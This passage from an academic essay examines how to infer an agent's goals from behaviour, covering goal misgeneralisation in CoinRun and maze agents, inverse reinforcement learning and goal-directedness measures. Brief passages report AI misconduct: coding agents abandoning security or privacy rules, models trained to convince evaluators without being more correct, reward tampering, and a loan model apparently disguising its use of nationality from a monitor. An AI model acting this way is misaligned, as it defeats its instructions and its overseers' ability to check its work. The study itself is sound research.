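The blocks score and the drift score both measure behaviour against the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) argues that agents explore little because developers typically optimise them to finish in few steps. A model that measures each block once might therefore be pursuing a quick finish very effectively. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal balancing food against saving energy, and argue that it is still useful to know how far a model pursues the goal it was given. That seems right, but a low score does not show that a model lacks goals.

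Training can also lead a model to depart from an instruction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow through 12 programming requests, while comments in the code contained arguments against it. One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini broke this rule increasingly often, and in all ten runs by the ninth request. It did not drift in this way when the rule required the check and the comments favoured speed. Judged by the rule alone, GPT-5 mini was failing to persist with its goal, but it may have been acting on a preference for security learned in training. The direction of drift varies between models, however. Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule protecting users' privacy when the comments said that fuller data would be more useful.

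## Which goal was learned? Success that fits several goals

An agent that succeeds on every training trial may still be pursuing something other than the task. If two outcomes always occur together in training, as escape and food did for Thorndike's kitten, the agent's learning curve can't show which one it pursues. To tell the goals apart, an experimenter has to create a situation where one outcome occurs without the other.

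### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, and earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

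The trained agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then put the coin in a random accessible place in each level. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that died or got stuck in the new levels would instead show a failure of capability.

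An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right. The trained agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it reached the end and kept jumping against the wall while the coin lay behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent of this kind scored about the same when they made the coin invisible.

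A little variety in training largely prevented the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent then coped with coins placed anywhere. The reward was the same in all these versions, so it did not by itself determine what the agent learned.

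### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found the same effect in mazes. They trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so it could not rely on location. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. If the designers wanted it to reach lines, it had learned the wrong goal, but "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" had fitted its training equally well.

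The two candidate goals need not coincide perfectly in training. In another game, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent was usually short of keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

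A low score in such a test could also mean that the agent has become incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by scoring agents on the suspected goal as well as the intended one. In its version of the key game, an agent could reach at most three chests, so one carrying more than three keys probably put too much weight on collecting keys.

### A goal of going right, or a habit?

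*Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments like these as the most direct evidence of "spontaneous goal emergence". But the CoinRun agent might only have a habit of going right and jumping when an obstacle appears.

Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. If its goal had been to reach the wall, where the coin had always been, it should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases it went through and kept moving right. The system's critic predicted the highest reward just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The actor therefore wasn't pursuing the places its critic rated most highly, although that is the actor's aim in Kenton and colleagues' model of such systems.

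This result counts against the wall as the goal, but it doesn't favour a goal of going right over a habit of going right. "It is trying to get as far right as possible" and "it moves right and jumps over whatever is in the way" predict the same behaviour in these levels. Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining goals through behaviour. They say an agent misgeneralises if it could quickly learn to do the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other task, and that it need not represent a goal. Langosco and colleagues require that a goal explain the behaviour better than a fixed rule does, but they calculated this only for paths they had constructed in a simple grid, not for the CoinRun agent.

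In the historical sense, the agent's goal is arguably still the coin, even though "it wants the coin" now predicts its behaviour badly. Training strengthened moves to the right because they led to coins, and when some of the coins were elsewhere during training, the agent learned different behaviour.

A level with a detour would help to separate a goal from a habit. Suppose a barrier blocks the way right, and the only way round it starts with a long walk to the left. An agent with only a habit of moving right would keep pushing against the barrier, whereas an agent with the goal of getting further right would turn round if it expected the detour to take it there. Taking the detour would be good evidence for a goal as long as training had included no similar detours. If the agent didn't take it, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have the goal but be unable to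 find the route. The experimenters could check this by putting a coin at the end of the detour and seeing how quickly the agent learned to take it.

The maze agent does better in this respect. The route to the top right corner of a maze often leads down or left, so a simple habit of moving up and right would not have got it there. It seems to have a goal in the predictive sense, at least in mazes like these. But the corner was the target in every training maze, so the network could have learned which move to make in each layout without representing the corner as an outcome. Experimenters could investigate this with a devaluation test. They would make the corner worthless in a separate phase that started the agent there, then see whether it still set out for the corner from elsewhere.

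### Language models

Shah and colleagues produced a similar effect without reinforcement in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the two unknown values in an expression such as j + o − 6, then evaluates it. Gopher then performed well on expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it output the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

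According to Shah and colleagues, Gopher learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering. That goal predicts its behaviour, but so does assuming that it continued the pattern of the examples, which all began with a question. The result shows that the examples fitted both rules, but it doesn't show that Gopher was pursuing either of them.

For models trained on people's ratings, the problem may be the ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The report classes this as goal misspecification, because the feedback was an imperfect measure of what the developers wanted. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent learned a different goal even though the reward was correct.

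It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Perhaps its training questions were nearly all innocent, so that "give an informative answer" fitted them as well as the intended goal did. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that in agents even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions. Scoring each intermediate step as well as the result might help, but according to that survey, the evidence comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and does not show that this would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

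### Why reward need not be the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against the view that all these agents have the same goal, reward, and are just bad at getting it in new places. Reward in training changes the network so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the calculations that led to this action, such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". It strengthens calculations about the button only if they also helped to produce the action. If they didn't, the robot might later learn what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

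Turner argues that training does not select specifically for agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object, training that rewards reaching the target also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, yet few people try above all to have as many descendants as possible. Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

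Turner proposes that an agent optimises reward if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward. One of Shah and colleagues' experiments is relevant because the agent could observe its own rewards. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with help from a partner program that often demonstrated that order. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its input included the penalties. An agent competently pursuing reward would have stopped following. "Follow the partner" therefore describes its goal better, though following could also be a habit rather than a goal.

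But some agents do pursue reward, including planners such as R-Max, which are built to do so. Turner restricts the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model like R-Max's, and accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward, would maximise it. A comment on another post, *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, makes the same point about tree search, in which a program looks ahead through possible moves, and about systems such as AlphaGo that combine tree search with learning.

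An agent without built-in search could also come to pursue reward. If it was already thinking about reward when it acted, success would strengthen those thoughts. Turner suggests that varied training might favour this, because "do whatever earns reward" helps with mazes and sonnets too, while thoughts about rubbish help only with tasks involving rubbish. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats tampering with the reward mechanism as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, which makes reward another candidate goal that fits the training trials, like the coin and the right-hand end of the level. Turner's selection argument shows that reward should not be favoured over other candidates, but it gives no reason to exclude it.

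### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning treats this as the mathematical problem of finding a reward function that a given policy maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead looks for a policy that maximises a given reward. A reward function fits if, in every situation, the agent's action leads to at least as much expected total reward as any alternative.

Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that any constant reward, including zero, makes all behaviour optimal, and that doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is optimal.

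A less obvious change is to add a potential-based term. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before action a, s′ is the situation after it, γ is the discount factor, and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. For example, an agent starts in room A and can reach room C directly or through room B. Reaching C earns 1 and ends the trial, and γ is 0.9. If Φ is 5 for room B and 0 for rooms A and C, then moving from A to B earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and moving from B to C earns 1 + 0 − 5 = −4.

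| Route | Total under the original reward | Total under the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 1 | 1 |
| A to B to C | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

The new reward adds a bonus for entering B and a penalty for leaving it. These cancel out on every route, so both agents go straight to C, and adding corridors would not make them behave differently.

### Choosing the environments

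Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment, and Amin and Singh treat these as different ways of writing the same incentives. Others lead to the same behaviour only in the environment the observer used, so experiments in other environments can tell them apart. CoinRun is an example of the second kind, because moving the coin was enough to distinguish the candidate goals.

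Their example is an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square y a little and pass through it when that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. In one layout, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows how much less it values y than x.

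If the experimenter can make actions lead anywhere, a few environments are enough. Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on where the agent is, which excludes potential-based terms other than constants. The experimenter first finds the best and worst squares by letting the agent choose between pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For every other square, the agent then chooses between staying there and a lottery between the worst and best squares. If it is indifferent when the chance of the worst is 30%, the square is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The experimenter can test all these squares at once and halve the remaining uncertainty with each new environment. For a grid of 100 squares, it would take about 7 environments to find the best square, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to find the value of each of the others to within 0.01.

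This method requires an agent that behaves optimally in every new environment. A frozen network that has learned to play one game will usually fail when its actions start to have different effects, and its failures would then look like preferences. Even optimal behaviour could never rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and happens to act as if it had preferences.

### Wrong assumptions about the agent

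Skalse and Abate ask how wrong an observer can be about how an agent chooses before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The assumption that the agent always acts optimally is the most fragile, since it tolerates no error. Suppose the agent in the three rooms chooses between its routes with probabilities proportional to e^(10Q), where Q is the route's total. It goes straight to C about 73% of the time and through B otherwise. An observer who assumes that the agent never makes mistakes would conclude that the routes are equally good.

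An observer who assumes noisy choices of this kind does better. The inferred reward will have the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes the best actions most often, even if the observer misjudges the pattern of the agent's mistakes. To rank all policies correctly, the observer has to be right about everything except the amount of noise.

None of the standard methods is robust to a wrong discount factor. An agent with the new reward from the example but a discount factor of 0.5 would go through B, because that route is worth 4.5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5. An observer who assumes 0.9 would calculate that the agent should go straight to C, and would reject the correct reward. Wrong assumptions about where actions lead cause the same problem. These results concern exact recovery of the optimal policies from unlimited data, and Skalse and Abate expect that small errors would usually do less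 harm.

### Predicting a choice when the goal is known

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its behaviour in a new environment, because the observer doesn't know what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this, assuming that the agent has a model of the world that correctly predicts what each action does in training, and that the agent always picks the action it expects to work best.

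In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments to make as many patients healthy as possible. In training, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. In training, 40% of patients had this better blood pressure naturally, and among them treatment 0 worked for half and treatment 1 for all. Nobody has seen how well the treatments would work for the other 60% if they had it too. Bellot and colleagues build two models of the world that both fit the training data perfectly. The models imply the following recovery rates.

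| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1, and one with the second would choose treatment 0. Watching a system in training cannot show which model it has. Treatment 1's advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points.

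More relevant experience narrows this range. If 90% of training patients had been in the group with the better blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so the observer could be sure which treatment the agent would choose. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when behaviour rules out an option, and show that observing the agent in several environments tightens the limits. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any option, however much earlier behaviour they have seen.

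The limits widen further if the agent has learned a different goal that tends to go with the intended one. If at least 90% of patients who test healthy are also healthy by the system's own measure, the guaranteed range for treatment 1's advantage grows to between −64 and +82 points. If there is no known link between the two measures, behaviour gives no information about the choice. In CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so the two goals matched perfectly. Because the coin's position never varied, even this perfect match put no limit on what the agent might do once someone moved the coin.

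## Goals as the hypothesis that best predicts behaviour

Behaviour in training can fit several goals, as it did for the agent that collected coins. We can choose among them by treating each as a hypothesis and testing how well it predicts what the agent does. In the predictive sense of "goal", having a goal means only that this goal predicts the agent's behaviour best, as long as the rival hypotheses include some that don't mention goals. Several researchers have tried to make this comparison exact, starting from an idea of Dennett's.

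### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system, which a thermostat can illustrate. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics to work out how far the metal strip will bend and whether it will close the circuit. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the device works as its makers intended, and so expects the heating to come on below the set temperature. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thermostat as a rational agent that wants the room at 20°, believes it is at 17°, and acts to warm it.

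The intentional stance needs beliefs as well as desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often allows a good guess at the third. Knowing only one helps much less. For example, someone who walks past a canteen at noon may not want lunch, or may think the canteen is shut.

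Dennett argues that the intentional stance is justified where it is useful for prediction. It adds little for a thermostat, because the mechanism is about as easy to describe as the supposed goal. For a falling stone, it is less useful than physics, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and takes the actions that best serve it, apart from occasional mistakes. For each class, the observer adds up the probability that each member would have produced the observed behaviour, weighted by how plausible that member was beforehand:

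M(device) = Σ w_d × P(behaviour | device d)

M(agent) = Σ w_u × P(behaviour | agent with goal u)

If the two classes start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

In principle, the devices could include every computer program, and a program's weight would halve with each extra bit of length. The experiments used a much smaller set. An object moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. An agent's goal was to reach one of the four balloons.

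Suppose the object takes ten steps across empty squares straight towards the red balloon, and the other balloons lie in other directions. Under the device hypothesis, each of the four moves starts with a probability of 1/4, and the probability of the repeated move rises with each step. The probability of all ten steps is then 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286. Under the agent hypothesis, the probability that the goal is red is 1/4, and the probability of making no mistakes in ten steps is 1/11 if every error rate was equally likely beforehand. Their product is 1/44. The odds are therefore 286 to 44 in favour of an agent, a probability of 87%.

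Orseau and colleagues tried several paths. The scores below are −ln M, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns back for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
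| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The fourth path counts as an agent's only because the researchers allowed agents to change goals. Without that allowance, the agent score was 92.1, and the device hypothesis would have scored better. An observer who assumes that a learner has the same goal throughout could similarly mistake it for a device.

The result also depends on which hypotheses are compared. The researchers chose the four goals by hand, and their devices could see only one square ahead, so a device with a longer memory would have been a stronger alternative. Their agents make mistakes at random, whereas an animal with a false belief tends to repeat the same mistake.

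Classifying a system as an agent supports attributing a goal to it only as a way of predicting its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without looking ahead. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights, but this does not show that the network represents winning.

### How much a goal improves prediction

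MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with chance instead of with devices. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a policy π a score for a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows π. The maximum is over a set of model policies π*. For each achievable level of average utility, this set contains the most random policy that achieves it. Using these models therefore requires no assumptions about the agent except its average utility under U, and the set covers incompetent agents as well as perfect ones.

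In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The model policies then have the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it approaches the cheese more and more reliably.

Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model that predicts it best also says 80%, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The score is

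MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always approaches the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that approaches it 80% of the time, because β can be negative. The measure reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, whether good or bad.

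Multiplying the utilities by a constant or adding a constant to them leaves the score unchanged. If the agent can't affect the utility, the score is 0. The maximum possible score grows with the number of decisions, so a higher score on a longer task doesn't necessarily mean the agent pursues the goal more strongly. When the goal is unknown, the observer can try a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score.

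MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 to 21.4 when the goal covered two to four squares. Many more policies do well on an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

In another test, a policy that was mostly optimal but acted at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the environment's own reward. This is probably because the model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random slips are as common at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. When the researchers searched for a utility function instead of using the environment's reward, the same policy scored 26.1. An agent can therefore score low because its mistakes follow an unexpected pattern, even if it has the goal.

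A high MEG score also means only that the goal predicts behaviour better than assuming random choice. A mouse with the fixed rule "move towards the smell" would score 0.69, the same as a mouse that worked out where each move led. The predictive sense requires a goal to predict better than the alternatives, and MEG alone does not show this. Orseau's method compares the goal with mechanisms, but only with those the observer includes.

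The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the goal of producing its own text would be uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. If Thorndike's kitten could affect whether it ate only by getting out of the box, it would score at least as high for escape as for food, so the measure could not show that food was its goal.

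### Any fixed behaviour is optimal for something

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) starts with an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer looks for imaginary environments in which that behaviour would be the best possible. Each environment receives the system's actions, returns what the system senses, and produces a success signal that the system can't detect. The supposed goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible. The imaginary environment stands for both the system's beliefs and its goal, and need not resemble the real one.

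Any system without randomness is provably the unique best solution for some environment where it can succeed or fail. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A robot that follows walls is therefore perfectly rational if we assume it believes that leaving the wall would make success impossible.

So fitting some goal does not set agents apart. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such contrived beliefs would ever help to explain a real agent, but their framework cannot rank attributions. Orseau's weights could rank them, because a belief that specifies every move takes about as long to state as the rule it replaces.

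The framework also shows how easily an observer can infer the wrong beliefs from a system's actions. Suppose a system's first step succeeds 90% of the time and takes it to room X, where action A would succeed again. Otherwise the step fails and takes it to room Y, where only action B succeeds. The system can't tell the rooms apart. If it needs only one success, it should choose B, because it has already succeeded if it is in X, and B raises its overall chance of success from 90% to 100%. An observer might instead expect it to choose A, since it is probably in X.

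McGregor and colleagues call the matching rule for updating beliefs "value-laden filtering". The observer uses Bayes' rule to update the beliefs it attributes to the system, but as if the system had also learned that it had not yet succeeded. The same reasoning applies to learning curves. An agent that needs to succeed only once has no reason to succeed again, so a drop in performance after its first success is not evidence that it never had the goal.

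### Predicting the course of learning

None of these three papers scores an agent while it improves, but MacDermott's measure extends to that case. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 50% of the time in the first stage of training, 80% in the second and 92% in the third. The policies at these stages score 0, 0.19 and 0.41. But with one choice between two options, the score depends only on how often the mouse goes towards the cheese, so its rise repeats what the learning curve already shows and adds no evidence of a goal.

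Testing how well a single hypothesis predicts all three stages is more informative. The table gives the average advantage per choice over a coin toss, measured as in MEG.

| Hypothesis | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues cheese, succeeding 92% of the time throughout | −0.61 | 0.12 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| It pursues cheese, succeeding 74% of the time throughout | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
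| Cheese strengthens the movement before it, removing 60% of mistakes per stage | 0 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

An observer who watched only the last stage, and assumed that the mouse had pursued cheese that competently all along, would have done slightly worse than a coin toss overall. The goal hypothesis can match the learning rule if the observer sets the mouse's competence separately for each stage, but then the observer is taking the improvement from the data instead of predicting it. The learning rule also predicts a success rate of about 97% in a fourth stage, while the goal hypothesis with adjustable competence makes no specific prediction.

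A defender of the goal hypothesis could say that the mouse wanted the cheese from the start but had to learn how to get it. Orseau's general definition allows this, since an agent may begin with uncertain beliefs and update them. But if the mouse was unsure only whether to move towards the smell or away from it, it would have found out in one trial, and its success rate should have jumped to nearly 100%. To predict a gradual rise, the defender has to add that the mouse learns slowly. Most of the prediction in this example then comes from the learning rule, which predicts how the mouse's behaviour changes across trials, while the goal predicts the behaviour it ends up with.

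Other learning curves favour the goal hypothesis. If Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats wanted food and already knew the maze, we would expect their sudden improvement. Lin, Zhu and colleagues' maze model explores more after a failed attempt, which we would expect if it is looking for the target and can use the record of where it has been, but also if it follows the simpler rule "go where you have not been". After a success, a model trying to reach the target should repeat the route that worked, whereas the simpler rule would send it to new squares.

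Once an agent has stopped improving, the goal and the learning rule may predict the same choices. More trials of the same kind then can't show which better explains the agent's behaviour, but a devaluation or contingency test might.

### A grid without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Several of their objections change MacDermott's mouse example. In one, the grid has no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good at obtaining it and random wandering looks like optimal pursuit. In another, a stone replaces the mouse, and because it can't move, it also does as well as it can. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

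MacDermott's formal definition already gives all three cases a score of 0, which is sensible. If every policy earns the same utility, the most random policy that earns it chooses by chance, so the goal hypothesis can't predict behaviour better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but they object that 0 is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, which makes every behaviour there equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem, because a score of 0 means that none of these behaviours is evidence of pursuing cheese.

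They say the black hole's score depends on how one models the situation. If arriving quickly has higher utility in the model, for example, the score can be above 0, but the observer is then testing for a different goal.

A mouse might search hard for cheese that isn't there. Its score for obtaining cheese would be 0, even though it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score shows only a lack of evidence of a goal from the chosen variables. The observer could instead score the mouse on something it can affect, such as how many likely hiding places it visits.

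The definition doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can test some of these differences, for instance by swapping one piece for another, but a more detailed description is always possible. There may also be no exact answer. Smith and colleagues describe someone who correctly believes they left a keycard at home, though there may be no fact about whether they believe it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. It seems reasonable to attribute a goal only as precisely as the tests support.

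Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice also remains largely unanswered. Each mouse smells the cheese and takes account of what the other does. If they are competing, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott's causal models can't contain loops in which each mouse's choice depends on the other's. Methods from game theory can handle some such loops, but they need strong assumptions, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

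An observer could hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat it as part of the other's environment, and score the other mouse. But if both mice are learning, each trial changes the environment for both, so the score applies only to their current pair of policies.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They still accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only where appropriate.

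### Frames of reference

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency as a whole. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. The choice is easiest to see for the boundary. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick held by a person can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

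These choices can determine whether a learner counts as improving at all. Suppose a language model with fixed weights writes notes after each trial and reads them before the next. If the notes are part of the agent, the agent changes between trials; otherwise it stays the same and receives a more useful input. Similarly, Abel and colleagues point out that a policy that always gives the same action for the same input is fixed by one standard, but by another it adapts whenever a new input changes its action.

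The attribution is still not arbitrary once the observer has chosen a frame. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the ground, and both can be measured. Similarly, observers who agree on the system, its options, the candidate goals, the rival hypotheses and the trials to predict can calculate which hypothesis predicts best. They will all calculate a score of 0.19 for the mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing between frames.

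The observer's choice of frame can still affect the result, so its timing matters. An observer who chooses the goal after seeing the behaviour can nearly always find one that fits, as McGregor's theorem shows. Stating the goals and rival hypotheses beforehand prevents this. Orseau's method also requires starting weights, and observers may disagree about them. The weights matter less as evidence accumulates, but only if the hypotheses make different predictions.

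### Interpreting language models

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider it as a reply to a puzzle about language models. If models only pass on human text, as photocopiers do, it is hard to explain cases in which they seem to refer to something new. Attributing intentions to them would explain these cases simply. They stress that, under interpretationism, a system need not be conscious or intelligent to have such attitudes, and even very simple creatures can have them.

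*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies similar ideas to language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory. In one example, an agent has many conversations during a day, and a party gradually takes shape. Without the goal of holding a party, little would connect the conversations. The paper suggests that the best candidate for an agent's desire is a statement in its memory that it has that desire, often part of the description it starts with.

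If desires are defined by behaviour, such a sentence is not enough, because the agent must also be disposed to act on it. For example, if the venue closes, an agent that wants to hold the party should look for another one, whereas an agent that merely tends to mention the party might keep inviting people to the closed venue.

Smith and colleagues point out that people already use the intentional stance successfully with language models. For example, a programmer may say that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one tool for managing Python software when the project uses another, and correct the mistake by adding a line to the prompt. Attributing this belief to Gemini helps the programmer see what to change.

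Language models are sometimes harder to interpret than animals. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, they may know neither its desires nor its beliefs and have only its behaviour to work from. The beliefs they attribute to it may also change with the prompt, and the model may treat a description of a test situation as an instruction to play a role. In conversation, a model's only actions are its words, so observers have no other behaviour to compare them with. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents acting in more complex environments may provide clearer evidence.

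Improvement across trials may not show whether an agent has a goal or a reflex. One paper discusses a model trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. The training data favoured some nationalities, and a monitor penalised the model for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to predict the biased decisions accurately, partly by describing applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language. It may have been trying to hide its use of nationality from the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of describing some nationalities more critically.

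Smith and colleagues expect the behaviour to be a reflex because the training was so narrow, but they think finding out would take further investigation. They recommend putting models in closely related situations that alter their supposed beliefs. For example, an experimenter could tell the loan model that nobody is monitoring its summaries. If the model was hiding something, it might now mention nationality openly, whereas a reflex should continue unchanged. A lack of change would be harder to interpret, because the model might also have disbelieved the experimenter.

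Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour should be the deciding evidence for a model's goals. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs and desires inside a model are too fragile to be decisive, and that researchers should ground these methods in behaviour.

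## Evidence from inside the agent

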